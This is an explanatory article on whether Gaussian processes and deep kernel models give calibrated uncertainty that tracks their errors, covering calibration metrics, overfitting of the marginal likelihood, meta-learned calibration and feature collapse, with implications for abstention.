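# Whether learned function-space models give calibrated uncertainty that tracks their errors, and what this offers for abstention

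## What are learned function-space models, and when is their uncertainty calibrated?

A function-space model defines a probability distribution over functions. An ordinary regression network learns a single function and returns one number for each input. A function-space model starts with many candidate functions, gives more weight to those that fit the data, and returns a predictive distribution for each input. For a house, it might predict a price of about £400,000, with a 90% chance that the true price is between £340,000 and £460,000. The classic example is the Gaussian process (GP), which statisticians used well before deep learning. In learned function-space models, chiefly deep kernel models, neural processes and prior-fitted networks, a neural network supplies some or all of the assumptions that a statistician would otherwise choose by hand.

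The spread matters as much as the price. If it is wide where the prediction is bad, a system can abstain on those cases (give no prediction) or defer them to a person or another model. If the spread is unrelated to the errors, abstaining discards good and bad predictions alike. A spread can also separate good predictions from bad ones quite well even when its values are all wrong, so "good uncertainty" has to mean more than one thing.

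### Gaussian processes

A GP is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. In the standard regression set-up, which Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, lay out, each label is a function value plus noise, $y_n = f(x_n) + \epsilon_n$, and the noise has variance $\sigma_n^2$. The kernel $k(x,x')$ sets the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$. A common choice for a single input is the squared exponential,

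$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

under which nearby inputs have similar function values and the lengthscale $\ell$ fixes how far the similarity reaches.

Write $K$ for the matrix of kernel values among the training inputs, $\mathbf{k}_*$ for the vector of kernel values between a new input $x_*$ and the training inputs, and $\mathbf{y}$ for the observed labels. With a prior mean of zero, the function's value at $x_*$ given the data is normal with mean and variance

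$$\mu_* = \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed labels. The variance is the prior variance minus the second term, which is the reduction due to the data. Suppose we have a single observation, $y = 2$ at $x = 0$, with $\sigma_f = \ell = 1$ and $\sigma_n = 0.1$. At $x = 0$ the posterior mean is 1.98 and the standard deviation is 0.10. One lengthscale away they are 1.20 and 0.80. Three lengthscales away they are 0.02 and 1.00, nearly the same as the prior.

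The variance formula does not include the labels. If the observation had been 20, the mean would be ten times larger, but the standard deviation would be the same. With a fixed kernel, a GP's uncertainty depends only on where the training inputs lie. The labels can affect it only through the settings $\sigma_f$, $\ell$ and $\sigma_n$, which users normally choose by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to the observed labels.

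*Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) defines epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty as the part that comes from noise that no amount of data removes. In a GP, the posterior variance $\sigma_*^2$ is epistemic and the noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ is aleatoric. The variance of a new label is their sum, so an interval for a label that leaves out the noise term is too narrow whenever the noise is appreciable.

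If the true function is a draw from the GP prior and the noise variance is correct, then the posterior predictive distribution (the distribution of a new label given the data, averaged over every function the prior allows) is exactly the label's conditional distribution, and 90% intervals contain the label 90% of the time. This coverage is an average over all the functions in the prior, so it isn't guaranteed for a particular function that the kernel describes badly.

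The error from a bad kernel can also persist as training data grows. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, fitted GPs with default settings to the 40-input version of Dixon-Price, a standard test function. Going from 400 to 1,600 training points lowered the root mean square error only from 0.455 to 0.431 of the label's standard deviation. They report that changing only the kernel improved the GP significantly on this function.

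### What the neural network learns

In an ordinary GP, the user chooses the kernel. A deep kernel model learns most of it. A neural network $g$ turns each input into a vector of features, and a standard kernel compares the features, $k(g(x), g(x'))$. Training, usually on the same marginal likelihood, therefore determines which inputs count as close. A neural process has no explicit kernel. It trains on many related tasks and learns to map a context set, the labelled examples of one task, directly to a predictive distribution at new inputs. The training tasks determine which sorts of function its predictions favour. A prior-fitted network (PFN), such as TabPFN or TabICL for tabular data, works in much the same way but trains on artificial tasks. Its designers write a program that generates synthetic datasets, which amounts to a prior over datasets, and a transformer trains by predicting held-out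 labels in these datasets. Johnson and colleagues explain that this training objective pushes the network's output towards the posterior predictive distribution under that prior. Given a new table, the PFN takes the labelled rows as context and predicts without further training.

Learning the prior weakens the calibration guarantee. A deep kernel model fits its prior, which has a very large number of network weights, to the same data it then conditions on, so the argument for an ordinary GP with a correct prior no longer applies. A version of that argument does hold for neural processes and PFNs if the network approximates the posterior predictive distribution well, but it guarantees calibration only on average over the training tasks. Whether a user's dataset resembles those tasks is an empirical question. TabPFN also returns a single predictive distribution that does not separate noise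 from uncertainty about the function, so a user cannot tell from it how much of the spread more data would remove.

### Calibration, sharpness and error ranking

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For regression, *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018) requires that, for every $p$ between 0 and 1, the label fall below the predicted $p$-quantile a fraction $p$ of the time in the long run. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes.

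Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argued that a forecaster should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. One of their simulations shows why calibration alone is too weak. Each day, the simulation draws a state $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster sees $\mu$ and states the outcome's distribution given $\mu$. A "climatological" forecaster ignores $\mu$ and states a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 every day. Both pass the quantile test, although the climatological forecaster provides no information about any particular day.

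The climatological forecaster also meets a stricter definition, distribution calibration, which *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2022) uses. It requires that among all cases with the same stated distribution, the labels follow that distribution. This rules out a model that is overconfident on some cases and underconfident on others, which the quantile test can miss because the two errors cancel. The climatological forecaster still passes because it states only one distribution, which is correct for the pool of all days.

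Sharp uncertainty estimates can still be poorly calibrated. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026) compares predictions of the temperature at which materials lose their magnetism. The sharpest model, a random forest, was poorly calibrated. The epistemic part of a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty was about as sharp and also too poorly calibrated to serve as a predictive interval by itself.

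Error ranking is the degree to which cases with higher stated uncertainty have larger errors. It depends only on order, so multiplying every stated standard deviation by the same positive number doesn't change it. A model can therefore have a high rank correlation between error and uncertainty even if all its intervals are far too narrow. Some papers confuse error ranking with calibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for Image-based Traffic Prediction across Cities* (2023), for example, treats a high rank correlation as a sign of a well-calibrated model.

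### How to measure them

Interval coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. For 90% intervals, it should be 0.90. Some papers instead measure the share of errors within one, two and three stated standard deviations. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) does this, with targets of 0.68, 0.95 and 0.997 from the normal distribution.

Expected calibration error extends the check from one level to many. In the form that *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) describes, it is the average gap between actual and nominal coverage over $m$ levels:

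$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|\text{Coverage}(1-\alpha_j) - (1-\alpha_j)\right|.$$

The calibration gap pools all cases, so overconfidence in some can cancel underconfidence in others. *Uncertain of uncertainties?* (Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues, 2023) showed this by simulating errors that were 25% too large where the stated uncertainty was low and 20% too small where it was high. Each half had a calibration gap of 0.07 on its own, but the gap for the two combined was close to zero.

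A binned version avoids much of the cancellation by sorting cases into bins by predicted uncertainty and comparing the predicted variance in each bin with the mean squared error there. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses 15 equal-sized bins. But a model that assigns every case the same uncertainty, equal to its average error, still passes, as *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) points out.

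The log likelihood scores the whole predictive distribution at once. For normal predictions with errors $e_i$ and stated standard deviations $\sigma_i$, the average negative log likelihood is

$$\text{NLL} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\ln 2\pi + \ln \sigma_i^2 + \frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}\right),$$

and lower is better. The last term punishes overconfidence and the middle one punishes needless width. This is a proper scoring rule, which in the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the distribution from which the outcome actually comes. (Their convention makes higher scores better; most recent work, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), has it the other way round.) The NLL has an awkward side, which is that it rewards accuracy as well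 as honest uncertainty. Rasmussen and colleagues warn that the more accurate of two models can have the lower NLL even if its uncertainties are random.

The interval score does a similar job for one interval. For an interval from $L$ to $U$ with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$, it is

$$S = (U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\, L - y) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\, y - U),$$

the width plus a penalty in proportion to the distance by which the interval misses. At 95% the penalty is 40 times that distance. One of the comparisons that Johnson and colleagues ran shows how much it can pick up. With 40 training points on an engineering problem called Buckling, a default GP had a root mean square error of 0.174 standard deviations of the label, against 0.419 for TabPFN. The GP's interval score was nevertheless far worse, 1.567 against 0.656, and 1.523 of it was penalty: its intervals were very narrow and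 it missed badly. TabPFN's score was almost all width.

Researchers usually measure error ranking with Spearman's rank correlation, which is the correlation between the ranks of the stated uncertainties and the ranks of the absolute errors. Its maximum is 1, but we shouldn't expect 1 even from correct uncertainties, because a case with a wide error distribution will often have a small error by luck. Rasmussen and colleagues drew errors from the normal distributions that the uncertainties described and got a correlation of 0.55. When they restricted the uncertainties to a range in which the largest was three times the smallest, the correlation fell to 0.31. They therefore recommend simulating the correlation that correct uncertainties would give and comparing the observed correlation with it.

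### Two models compared

Suppose half of all cases are easy, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, and half are hard, with standard deviation 3. Two models make identical predictions but differ in their uncertainty estimates. Model A gives every case the same 90% interval, plus or minus 3.85. Model B assigns a standard deviation of 0.5 to easy cases and 1.5 to hard ones, half the correct values.

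| | Model A | Model B | Model B, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% intervals, all cases | 90% | 59% | 90% |
| Coverage, easy cases | about 100% | 59% | 90% |
| Coverage, hard cases | 80% | 59% | 90% |
| Mean interval width | 7.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Interval score (lower is better) | 10.5 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Rank correlation with absolute error | none | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Root mean square error, all cases | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
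| Root mean square error after dropping the less certain half | no basis for dropping | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A has perfect overall coverage and B has terrible coverage, but B is much better for abstention. B's uncertainty identifies exactly the hard half of the cases, and dropping them cuts the root mean square error from 2.24 to 1, at an answered fraction (the share of cases on which the model still predicts) of 50%. A's interval is the same for every case, so it can only support dropping cases at random, which leaves the expected squared error unchanged. On hard cases, A's 90% interval also misses twice as often as stated.

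B's fault is easy to correct. Doubling its stated standard deviations brings coverage to 90% in both groups without changing the ranking, and the doubled intervals are narrower on average than A's. Rescaling can't do the same for A, because its stated standard deviation is constant and would stay constant. The correct standard deviations would also give a rank correlation of 0.51 here, so B's modest value doesn't indicate a fault in its ranking.

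The interval score ranks A ahead of the unrepaired B, 10.5 to 12.5. But it penalizes B heavily for an error of scale, which does not affect which cases to drop first. A proper score is therefore not enough to determine which uncertainty is better for deciding when to abstain.

Real models have milder forms of A's problem. Rasmussen and colleagues trained random forests on between 100 and 150,000 molecules to predict how each molecule divides between an oily solvent and water. The seven forests with at least 1,000 training molecules had a small average calibration gap, 0.01 or less, but their rank correlations were only 0.10 to 0.14, where correct uncertainties would have given 0.18 to 0.21. Across binned cases, the actual error rose only 0.55 to 0.69 times as fast as the stated uncertainty.

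*Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* similarly reports that no method did well on all four measures of uncertainty. Networks that output a mean and a variance were well calibrated by the binned measure but did poorly on the measures of how uncertainty relates to error on unseen kinds of data.

### Kinds of distribution shift

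All of these measures describe a model on a particular set of data. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. It can take several forms, which affect the model's uncertainty differently.

The inputs may change while their relation to the label stays the same, as when a model trained on city flats has to price farmhouses. The variance of a GP with a fixed kernel at least moves in the right direction, growing back towards its prior value as the new input gets further from the training inputs. A deep kernel model measures distance between features, so its variance grows only if the network gives the farmhouse features far from those of the training flats.

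The relation between input and label may change while the inputs look the same. For example, identical flats might sell for 15% less after interest rates jump. The GP variance formula has no term that reflects this change, because the new inputs lie exactly where the old ones did. The errors therefore grow while the intervals stay the same, until someone supplies new labels.

Neural processes and PFNs may also face a task unlike those they were trained on. For example, a network trained on smooth functions may receive a table in which the label jumps at a threshold. Even if the labelled and query rows come from the same distribution, the predictive distribution can be wrong because the learned prior gives such functions too little weight.

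*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* removes existing miscalibration before measuring how a shift affects coverage. It first adjusts the intervals until their coverage on validation data is exactly the nominal 90%, then measures coverage on the test data. A large drop on a large test set is then hard to attribute to anything except the difference between the validation and test data.

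## Does a deep kernel model become less certain where it is wrong?

A Gaussian process (GP) with a fixed kernel can't become less certain where it is wrong, because its posterior variance doesn't depend on the labels. A deep kernel model uses the same variance formula but learns its kernel from the labels, so its uncertainty could in principle reflect its errors. Whether it does depends on the training objective. Andrew Gordon Wilson and three co-authors, who coined the name "deep kernel learning" in 2016, expected this objective to limit the model's complexity without regularization or cross-validation. Ober and colleagues tested this and found that the objective can lead to worse overfitting than in an ordinary neural network.

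### What training rewards

The objective is the log of the marginal likelihood. With $N$ training labels and $C=K+\sigma_n^2 I$, it is

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\frac{1}{2}\log|C| - \frac{1}{2}\mathbf{y}^\top C^{-1}\mathbf{y} - \frac{N}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The first term, the complexity term, lowers the likelihood when the prior spreads its probability over many different patterns of labels, because the determinant is then large. The second, the data-fit term, is very negative when the observed labels would be unusual under the prior. Training adjusts the network's weights together with the signal variance, lengthscales and noise variance to maximize the sum.

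For two training inputs with signal variance 1, noise variance 0.01 and correlation $\rho$ between their function values, the determinant of the covariance matrix is $1.01^2-\rho^2$. Raising $\rho$ from near 0 to 0.99 increases the complexity term from $-0.01$ to $1.61$, a gain of about 1.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The data-fit term starts at $-0.99$ and rises to $-0.50$ if both labels are 1, but falls to $-50$ if they are 1 and $-1$. The changes in the two terms cancel when the labels are about 1 and 0.6, so a high correlation increases the sum of the two terms when the labels are fairly similar.

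The same correlations determine the uncertainty at new inputs. A test point that correlates 0.99 with one training point has a posterior variance of $1-0.99^2/1.01=0.030$, or a standard deviation of 0.17. If the correlation were near 0, the standard deviation would be about 1. The variance doesn't depend on the true value at the test point, so the model will be confident in a wrong prediction if the network wrongly gives a test input almost the same features as a training input.

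### How errors can affect the variance

One way the training labels can affect the variance is through the fitted noise variance, which in the standard model is a single number for all inputs. In the earlier example, where easy and hard cases have error standard deviations of 1 and 3, the best single noise variance is the average of the two error variances, 5. If both groups are equally dense in feature space, every case then gets the same standard deviation, 2.24, and the model has the same fault as Model A.

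The training loss is high when the model assigns a high correlation to inputs with very different labels, so training the network's weights tends to move the features of those inputs apart. A test input whose features fall in the gap gets a larger variance. A deep kernel model can therefore become less certain where the function changes quickly, but it learns this only from differences among the training labels. If the network is flexible enough to fit every training label, it leaves no residuals from which to estimate the noise, and the noise variance shrinks towards zero for all inputs.

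### Why training may correlate everything

Ober and colleagues proved a result about the data-fit term that holds for any kernel with an adjustable signal variance, $k=\sigma_f^2\hat{k}$. Write the noise variance as $\sigma_n^2=\sigma_f^2\hat{\sigma}_n^2$, and let $A=\hat{K}+\hat{\sigma}_n^2 I$. Then, up to a constant,

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\frac{N}{2}\log\sigma_f^2 - \frac{1}{2}\log|A| - \frac{1}{2\sigma_f^2}\mathbf{y}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{y}.$$

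Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_f^2$ to zero gives $\sigma_f^2=\mathbf{y}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{y}/N$. Substituting this into the last term leaves exactly $-N/2$, whatever the labels and whatever the rest of the kernel. At the optimum, then, two kernels can differ in marginal likelihood only through the complexity penalty,

$$\frac{1}{2}\log|C| = \frac{N}{2}\log\sigma_f^2 + \frac{1}{2}\log|A|.$$

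Ober and colleagues argued that training can't reduce $\sigma_f$ much without compromising the fit, so it mainly reduces $\log|A|$. It can do this by correlating all the points as much as possible, including unrelated ones.

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, accept the algebra and dispute the conclusion. The optimal $\sigma_f^2$ is not a fixed number. It depends on the labels and on the rest of the kernel, and putting it back into the penalty gives

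$$\frac{N}{2}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\mathbf{y}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{y}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\log|A|,$$

which contains a data-fit term after all. They add that the original argument would apply equally to an ordinary squared exponential kernel. Training would then always choose a huge lengthscale, and standard GP fits would look almost like straight lines, which they don't.

The two-point example supports their claim. With $\hat{\sigma}_n^2$ held at 0.01 and $\sigma_f^2$ re-optimized each time, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.99 lowers the penalty by 2.3 nats if the labels are equal and raises it by 2.3 nats if they are opposite. So the $-N/2$ result doesn't by itself show that training will correlate all the data points.

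It doesn't rule it out either. A network with thousands of weights may find features under which nearly all points are highly correlated and the labels still fit. There is evidence of a bias toward high correlation even without a network. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022), Lotfi, Izmailov, Wilson and colleagues fitted ordinary GPs to 100 datasets drawn from a GP with a lengthscale of 4. Maximizing the marginal likelihood consistently overestimated the lengthscale, especially with fewer than 20 points, and the bias disappeared as the data grew. Experiments would have to show how much further a deep kernel goes.

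### The experiments

Ober and colleagues first tested a deep kernel model on a standard one-dimensional problem with 200 points. Its network had hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and turned each input into two features. An ordinary GP gave a smooth fit. The deep kernel model's fit was jagged, extrapolated wildly beyond the data, and was worse than the fit from the same network trained on squared error. The data-fit term settled near $-100$, the value the theorem gives for 200 points. The learned correlations were close to 1 across the whole input range, and runs with lower final correlations also had lower final marginal likelihoods. This is direct evidence that training found the solution that the theorem only shows is possible, although five runs from different starting weights gave quite different fits.

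They then used five regression datasets from the public UCI repository, with 20 random splits each. They trained the deep kernel in two ways: full-batch, which computes each update from the whole training set, and minibatch, which computes each update from a small random subset. The table gives the results per data point, and higher values are always better.

| Dataset | Marginal likelihood, full batch | Marginal likelihood, minibatch | Test log likelihood, full batch | Test log likelihood, minibatch | Test log likelihood, ordinary GP |
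|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.47 | 0.47 | −67.55 | −1.12 | −0.33 |
| Energy | 3.01 | 1.21 | −2.63 | 1.22 | 0.15 |
| Kin40k | 1.41 | 2.62 | 1.33 | 1.73 | 0.33 |
| Power | 0.57 | 0.25 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Protein | −0.32 | −0.35 | −1.86 | −1.29 | −1.00 |

On every dataset except Kin40k, full-batch training reached a higher marginal likelihood than minibatch training but a worse test result. The comparison in the first two columns is not exact, because the minibatch figures and the full-batch figures for the three larger datasets are lower bounds on the marginal likelihood. Even so, the results are good reason not to treat a higher marginal likelihood as a sign of a better deep kernel model.

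The damage is mostly to the uncertainty estimates. On Energy, the full-batch deep kernel had a test root mean square error of 0.05 standard deviations of the label, against 0.20 for the ordinary GP, but its log likelihood was far worse. On Boston, its training error was zero to two decimal places, its test error was 0.41, and its log likelihood was $-67.55$. A model with the same test error that gave every test point the same standard deviation would score that badly if the standard deviation were about 0.035, a twelfth of its typical error. A plain network with a single noise estimate, also trained full-batch, scored even worse on Boston, at $-132.41$, but scored better than the full-batch deep kernel on Energy, Power and Protein.

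Minibatch training did much better, and Ober and colleagues concluded that the random noise in its updates, rather than the marginal likelihood, protects deep kernels from overfitting in practice. If so, larger batches should make overfitting worse. They tested this on UTKFace, a collection of 23,708 face images labelled with age, using a deep image network with a GP on its last ten features. They trained the network alone first, then jointly with the GP. Increasing the batch size from 100 to 200 raised the lower bound on the marginal likelihood from 1.03 to 1.43 and lowered the test root mean square error from 0.38 to 0.34, but the test log likelihood fell from $-4.74$ to $-10.43$.

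That fall is not strong evidence on its own, because it comes from three runs with standard errors of 1.35 and 2.94. The repeat with randomly cropped and flipped training images is more convincing, because the test log likelihood fell from $-0.76$ to $-1.55$, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.17. On the uncropped images, the deep kernel still did far better than the plain network, which scored $-48.73$.

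The classification experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At a batch size of 100, the calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.18 for the plain network and 0.15 for the jointly trained deep kernel model. Both were 79% accurate. Keeping the pretrained network fixed and training only the Gaussian process on top gave a calibration error of 0.14.

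The most direct evidence comes from the CIFAR-10 images that the model misclassified. The jointly trained model's average log likelihood on these images was $-5.24$, equivalent to a probability of about 0.5% for the true class. With batches of 500, it fell to $-6.63$, or about 0.13%. With the network fixed, the larger batches raised it from $-5.10$ to $-4.73$. Larger batches therefore made the model more confident in its mistakes only when training could also change the features.

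Combining a network with a GP can also produce underconfidence. *Calibrating Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes* (Tran, Bonilla and colleagues, 2018) compared existing combinations of image networks and GPs on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The minibatch form of deep kernel learning by Wilson's group was overconfident, while another hybrid was underconfident, so putting a GP on top of a network did not reliably calibrate it.

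### Averaging over the network's weights

Deep kernel learning averages over functions but uses a single setting of the network's weights, so it doesn't account for uncertainty about the weights. Ober and colleagues instead sampled many plausible settings and averaged the predictions. On the 200-point problem, this completely removed the overfitting and made the uncertainty outside the data even larger than the ordinary GP's.

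The method they used there is too slow for large datasets, so on the images they used a faster approximation that adds noise to the minibatch updates. The deep kernel's test log likelihood on UTKFace rose from $-4.74$ to 0.42, and its root mean square error fell from 0.38 to 0.16. But the plain network gained about as much from the same treatment, reaching a log likelihood of 0.39 with the same error, so nearly all of the improvement came from averaging over the weights rather than from the GP. The GP mattered more on CIFAR-10, where averaging lowered the deep kernel's calibration error slightly, from 0.15 to 0.13, but left the plain network's at 0.18.

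Sampling also loses an advantage of deep kernels, which otherwise need only one pass through the network per prediction. Tran and colleagues used a substitute that takes less computation, Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network at prediction time and averages the results. Their own hybrid with dropout had a calibration error of 0.050 on CIFAR-100, but again, an image network with dropout and no GP did about as well. When they added dropout to the hybrid that had been underconfident on CIFAR-100, it misclassified 82% of the images and had a calibration error of 0.527. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports no benefit from dropout in a small deep kernel model. It suggests that the model's inducing points, a limited set of points that stand in for the full data, were already preventing overconfidence.

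Other remedies restrict what the marginal likelihood can fit. *DTI-GP* (2025), a model of how drugs bind to proteins, uses precomputed descriptions of the molecules and proteins, so much less of the representation can overfit. It also trains on minibatches. *From Deep Additive Kernel Learning to Last-Layer Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) changes the structure of the kernel and reports less overfitting than earlier deep kernel methods. Other methods limit how far the network can distort distances between inputs. They address feature collapse, in which different inputs end up with nearly the same features. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) still lists feature collapse among the causes of overconfidence in unconstrained deep kernels.

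Lotfi and colleagues changed the objective itself. The log marginal likelihood equals a sum over the training points, in which each term is the log density of one label given the labels before it:

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

The early terms of the marginal likelihood measure how well the model predicts after seeing almost no data, which matters little to someone who will use it after training on all the data. The conditional marginal likelihood drops these terms. When Lotfi and colleagues trained deep kernels to maximize only the last tenth of the terms, test performance improved on small training sets, and the advantage shrank as the sets grew. They don't claim the method prevents overfitting in general, since it still chooses a single best setting of the weights.

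### Learning the calibration from many tasks

All of these models fit the kernel to the same data they then condition on. If many related tasks are available, a model can instead learn the kernel from some tasks and use it on others. Iwata and Kumagai (2023) did this in *Meta-Learning to Calibrate Gaussian Processes with Deep Kernels for Regression Uncertainty Estimation*, and also trained directly for calibration.

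Their network, kernel and noise variance are the same for every task. In a new task the GP conditions on 10 to 30 labelled examples without refitting any of these settings, so its variance contains none of the new task's labels, not even indirectly. A second step brings the labels in. For each labelled example $n$, let $u_n$ be the probability that the GP gives to values below the true label. For a calibrated model, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method builds a smoothed count of how many fall below $p$,

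$$r(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Phi\left(\frac{p-u_n}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\sigma$ sets the smoothing. It then replaces each stated probability $p$ with $\alpha p+(1-\alpha)r(p)$. Every step is differentiable, so training can adjust the network, $\sigma$ and $\alpha$ together to reduce a weighted sum of squared error and calibration error on held-out points from the training tasks.

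The tests used five collections of tasks: two climate measures across regions of North America, exam scores across schools, and two sets of shop sales. The table shows the calibration error on new tasks with 30 labelled examples each.

| Tasks | Deep kernel across tasks | With learned calibration | Ordinary GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and moisture | 0.144 | 0.086 | 0.145 |
| Temperature | 0.116 | 0.082 | 0.114 |
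| School exams | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Grocery sales (Tafeng) | 0.183 | 0.081 | 0.183 |
| Weekly product sales | 0.099 | 0.076 | 0.102 |

The mean squared error hardly changed. The improvement in calibration is larger than it looks, because each task had only 30 test points, and with so few, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a calibration error of about 0.06 by chance. The school results were therefore already as good as this test can measure, and the others moved most of the way to that level.

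Surprisingly, the last column shows that the ordinary GP, whose kernel settings also came from the training tasks, was almost exactly as badly calibrated as the deep kernel, so overfitting by the network can't be the main explanation here. In the example that Iwata and Kumagai plot, the uncorrected intervals are too wide, whereas those on the UCI datasets were too narrow. Removing the calibration error from their training objective did more harm than removing the step that corrects the output afterwards. On the heat and moisture tasks, the average of squared error and calibration error rose from 0.077 to 0.122 without the calibration term in training, and to 0.094 without the correction step.

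None of this shows that the model is less certain where it is wrong. Within a task, the correction is the same increasing function for every input, so it multiplies the width of every 90% interval by the same factor and leaves the cases ranked by the GP's variance. Any improvement in how well this ranking matches the errors would have to come from changes to the network during training, but Iwata and Kumagai measured only calibration and squared error.

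*Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) takes the kernel from a scientific theory instead of from related datasets, and applies it to recordings of neurons. After 1,400 observations, an ordinary GP had very little epistemic uncertainty near the data, while the GP with the theory-based kernel kept a reasonable amount. Low epistemic uncertainty after so many observations isn't wrong in itself, because the noise term is supposed to cover the remaining scatter. The theory-based model also had better predictive densities across the neurons, which is stronger evidence in its favor.

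### Does the variance rank errors?

Ober and colleagues, Tran and colleagues, and Iwata and Kumagai all measured calibration or log likelihood. A model can do badly on both and still rank its errors well, as Model B did. Excessive correlation probably damages the ranking too. With signal variance 1 and noise variance 0.01, the predicted standard deviation of a new label rises from 0.14 to 1.00 as its correlation with a training point falls from 1 to 0. If training pushes all correlations above 0.99, the range is only 0.14 to 0.20, so the largest standard deviation is less than one and a half times the smallest. In the simulation by Rasmussen and colleagues, even correct uncertainties had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the errors when the largest uncertainty was three times the smallest.

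Recent tests on close relatives of deep kernel models are more encouraging. *Active learning for photonic crystals* (2026) uses a Bayesian last layer, which amounts to a deep kernel model with a linear kernel on the features. The model's variance determines which photonic crystals, materials whose repeating structure controls how light travels through them, to label next. At every stage, the rank correlation between variance and squared error on test data was positive and similar to that of a deep ensemble, a set of separately trained networks that takes several times as much compute. This is enough for choosing what to label, but a positive correlation is a weak standard for abstention.

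*AdaptNTK* (2026) tests uncertainty estimates for neural networks that predict the forces on atoms in molecules. Its neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by how the network's output at each would change if its weights changed. On held-out arrangements of atoms, the resulting uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.683 with the error, higher than deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and two other methods achieved. Each arrangement's error presumably combines the errors for many atoms, which would make it less subject to chance than the error of a single prediction, so 0.683 shouldn't be compared with the 0.31 above. The result does show that a variance computed from the similarities a network has learned can track errors closely. It is weaker evidence about deep kernels trained by marginal likelihood, since that training can change the similarities.

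## Can a deep kernel model be made to notice inputs far from its training data?

A deep kernel model becomes uncertain about an unfamiliar input only if its network gives that input features unlike those of the training data. Suppose a network trained on city flats learns to price them from floor area alone, because area explains nearly all the variation in their prices. It then gives an 80-square-metre farmhouse almost the same features as an 80-square-metre flat, which is an example of feature collapse. The model is therefore about as confident about the farmhouse as about the flat, although its training data contained no farmhouses.

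### Feature collapse

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrate feature collapse with two clusters of points in a plane, one for each class, surrounded by a grid of unrelated points. An unconstrained network squeezes the whole plane onto a line, which is all it needs to separate two classes. One grid point that was well away from both clusters lands on top of one of them.

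They attribute this to the training objective, arguing that the marginal likelihood can grow without limit if the network can map two training points to the same features and the noise variance can shrink to zero. As in the earlier two-point example, the two labels must agree. This is easily satisfied in classification, where thousands of training images share each label. But the objective contains only training inputs, so it directly explains why those would get similar features and only indirectly why unfamiliar inputs would get them too. The more likely reason for the latter is the one in the farmhouse example, that the network discards whatever doesn't help predict the training labels, which may be what distinguishes an unfamiliar input.

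### Distance awareness and the two-sided bound

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, ask what a classifier should predict outside the region its training data covers. The labels there could follow any pattern, so spreading probability evenly over the classes gives the best worst case. The best prediction overall is a weighted average of the learned prediction and the even one, with weights equal to the probabilities that the input lies inside and outside the familiar region, respectively. A model therefore needs a measure of how familiar an input is, and they propose distance from the training data.

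Preparing for the worst case can make a model too pessimistic. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) concede in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that an unfamiliar class may resemble a familiar one, as pickup trucks resemble trucks, and that spreading probability evenly across the classes is then too cautious.

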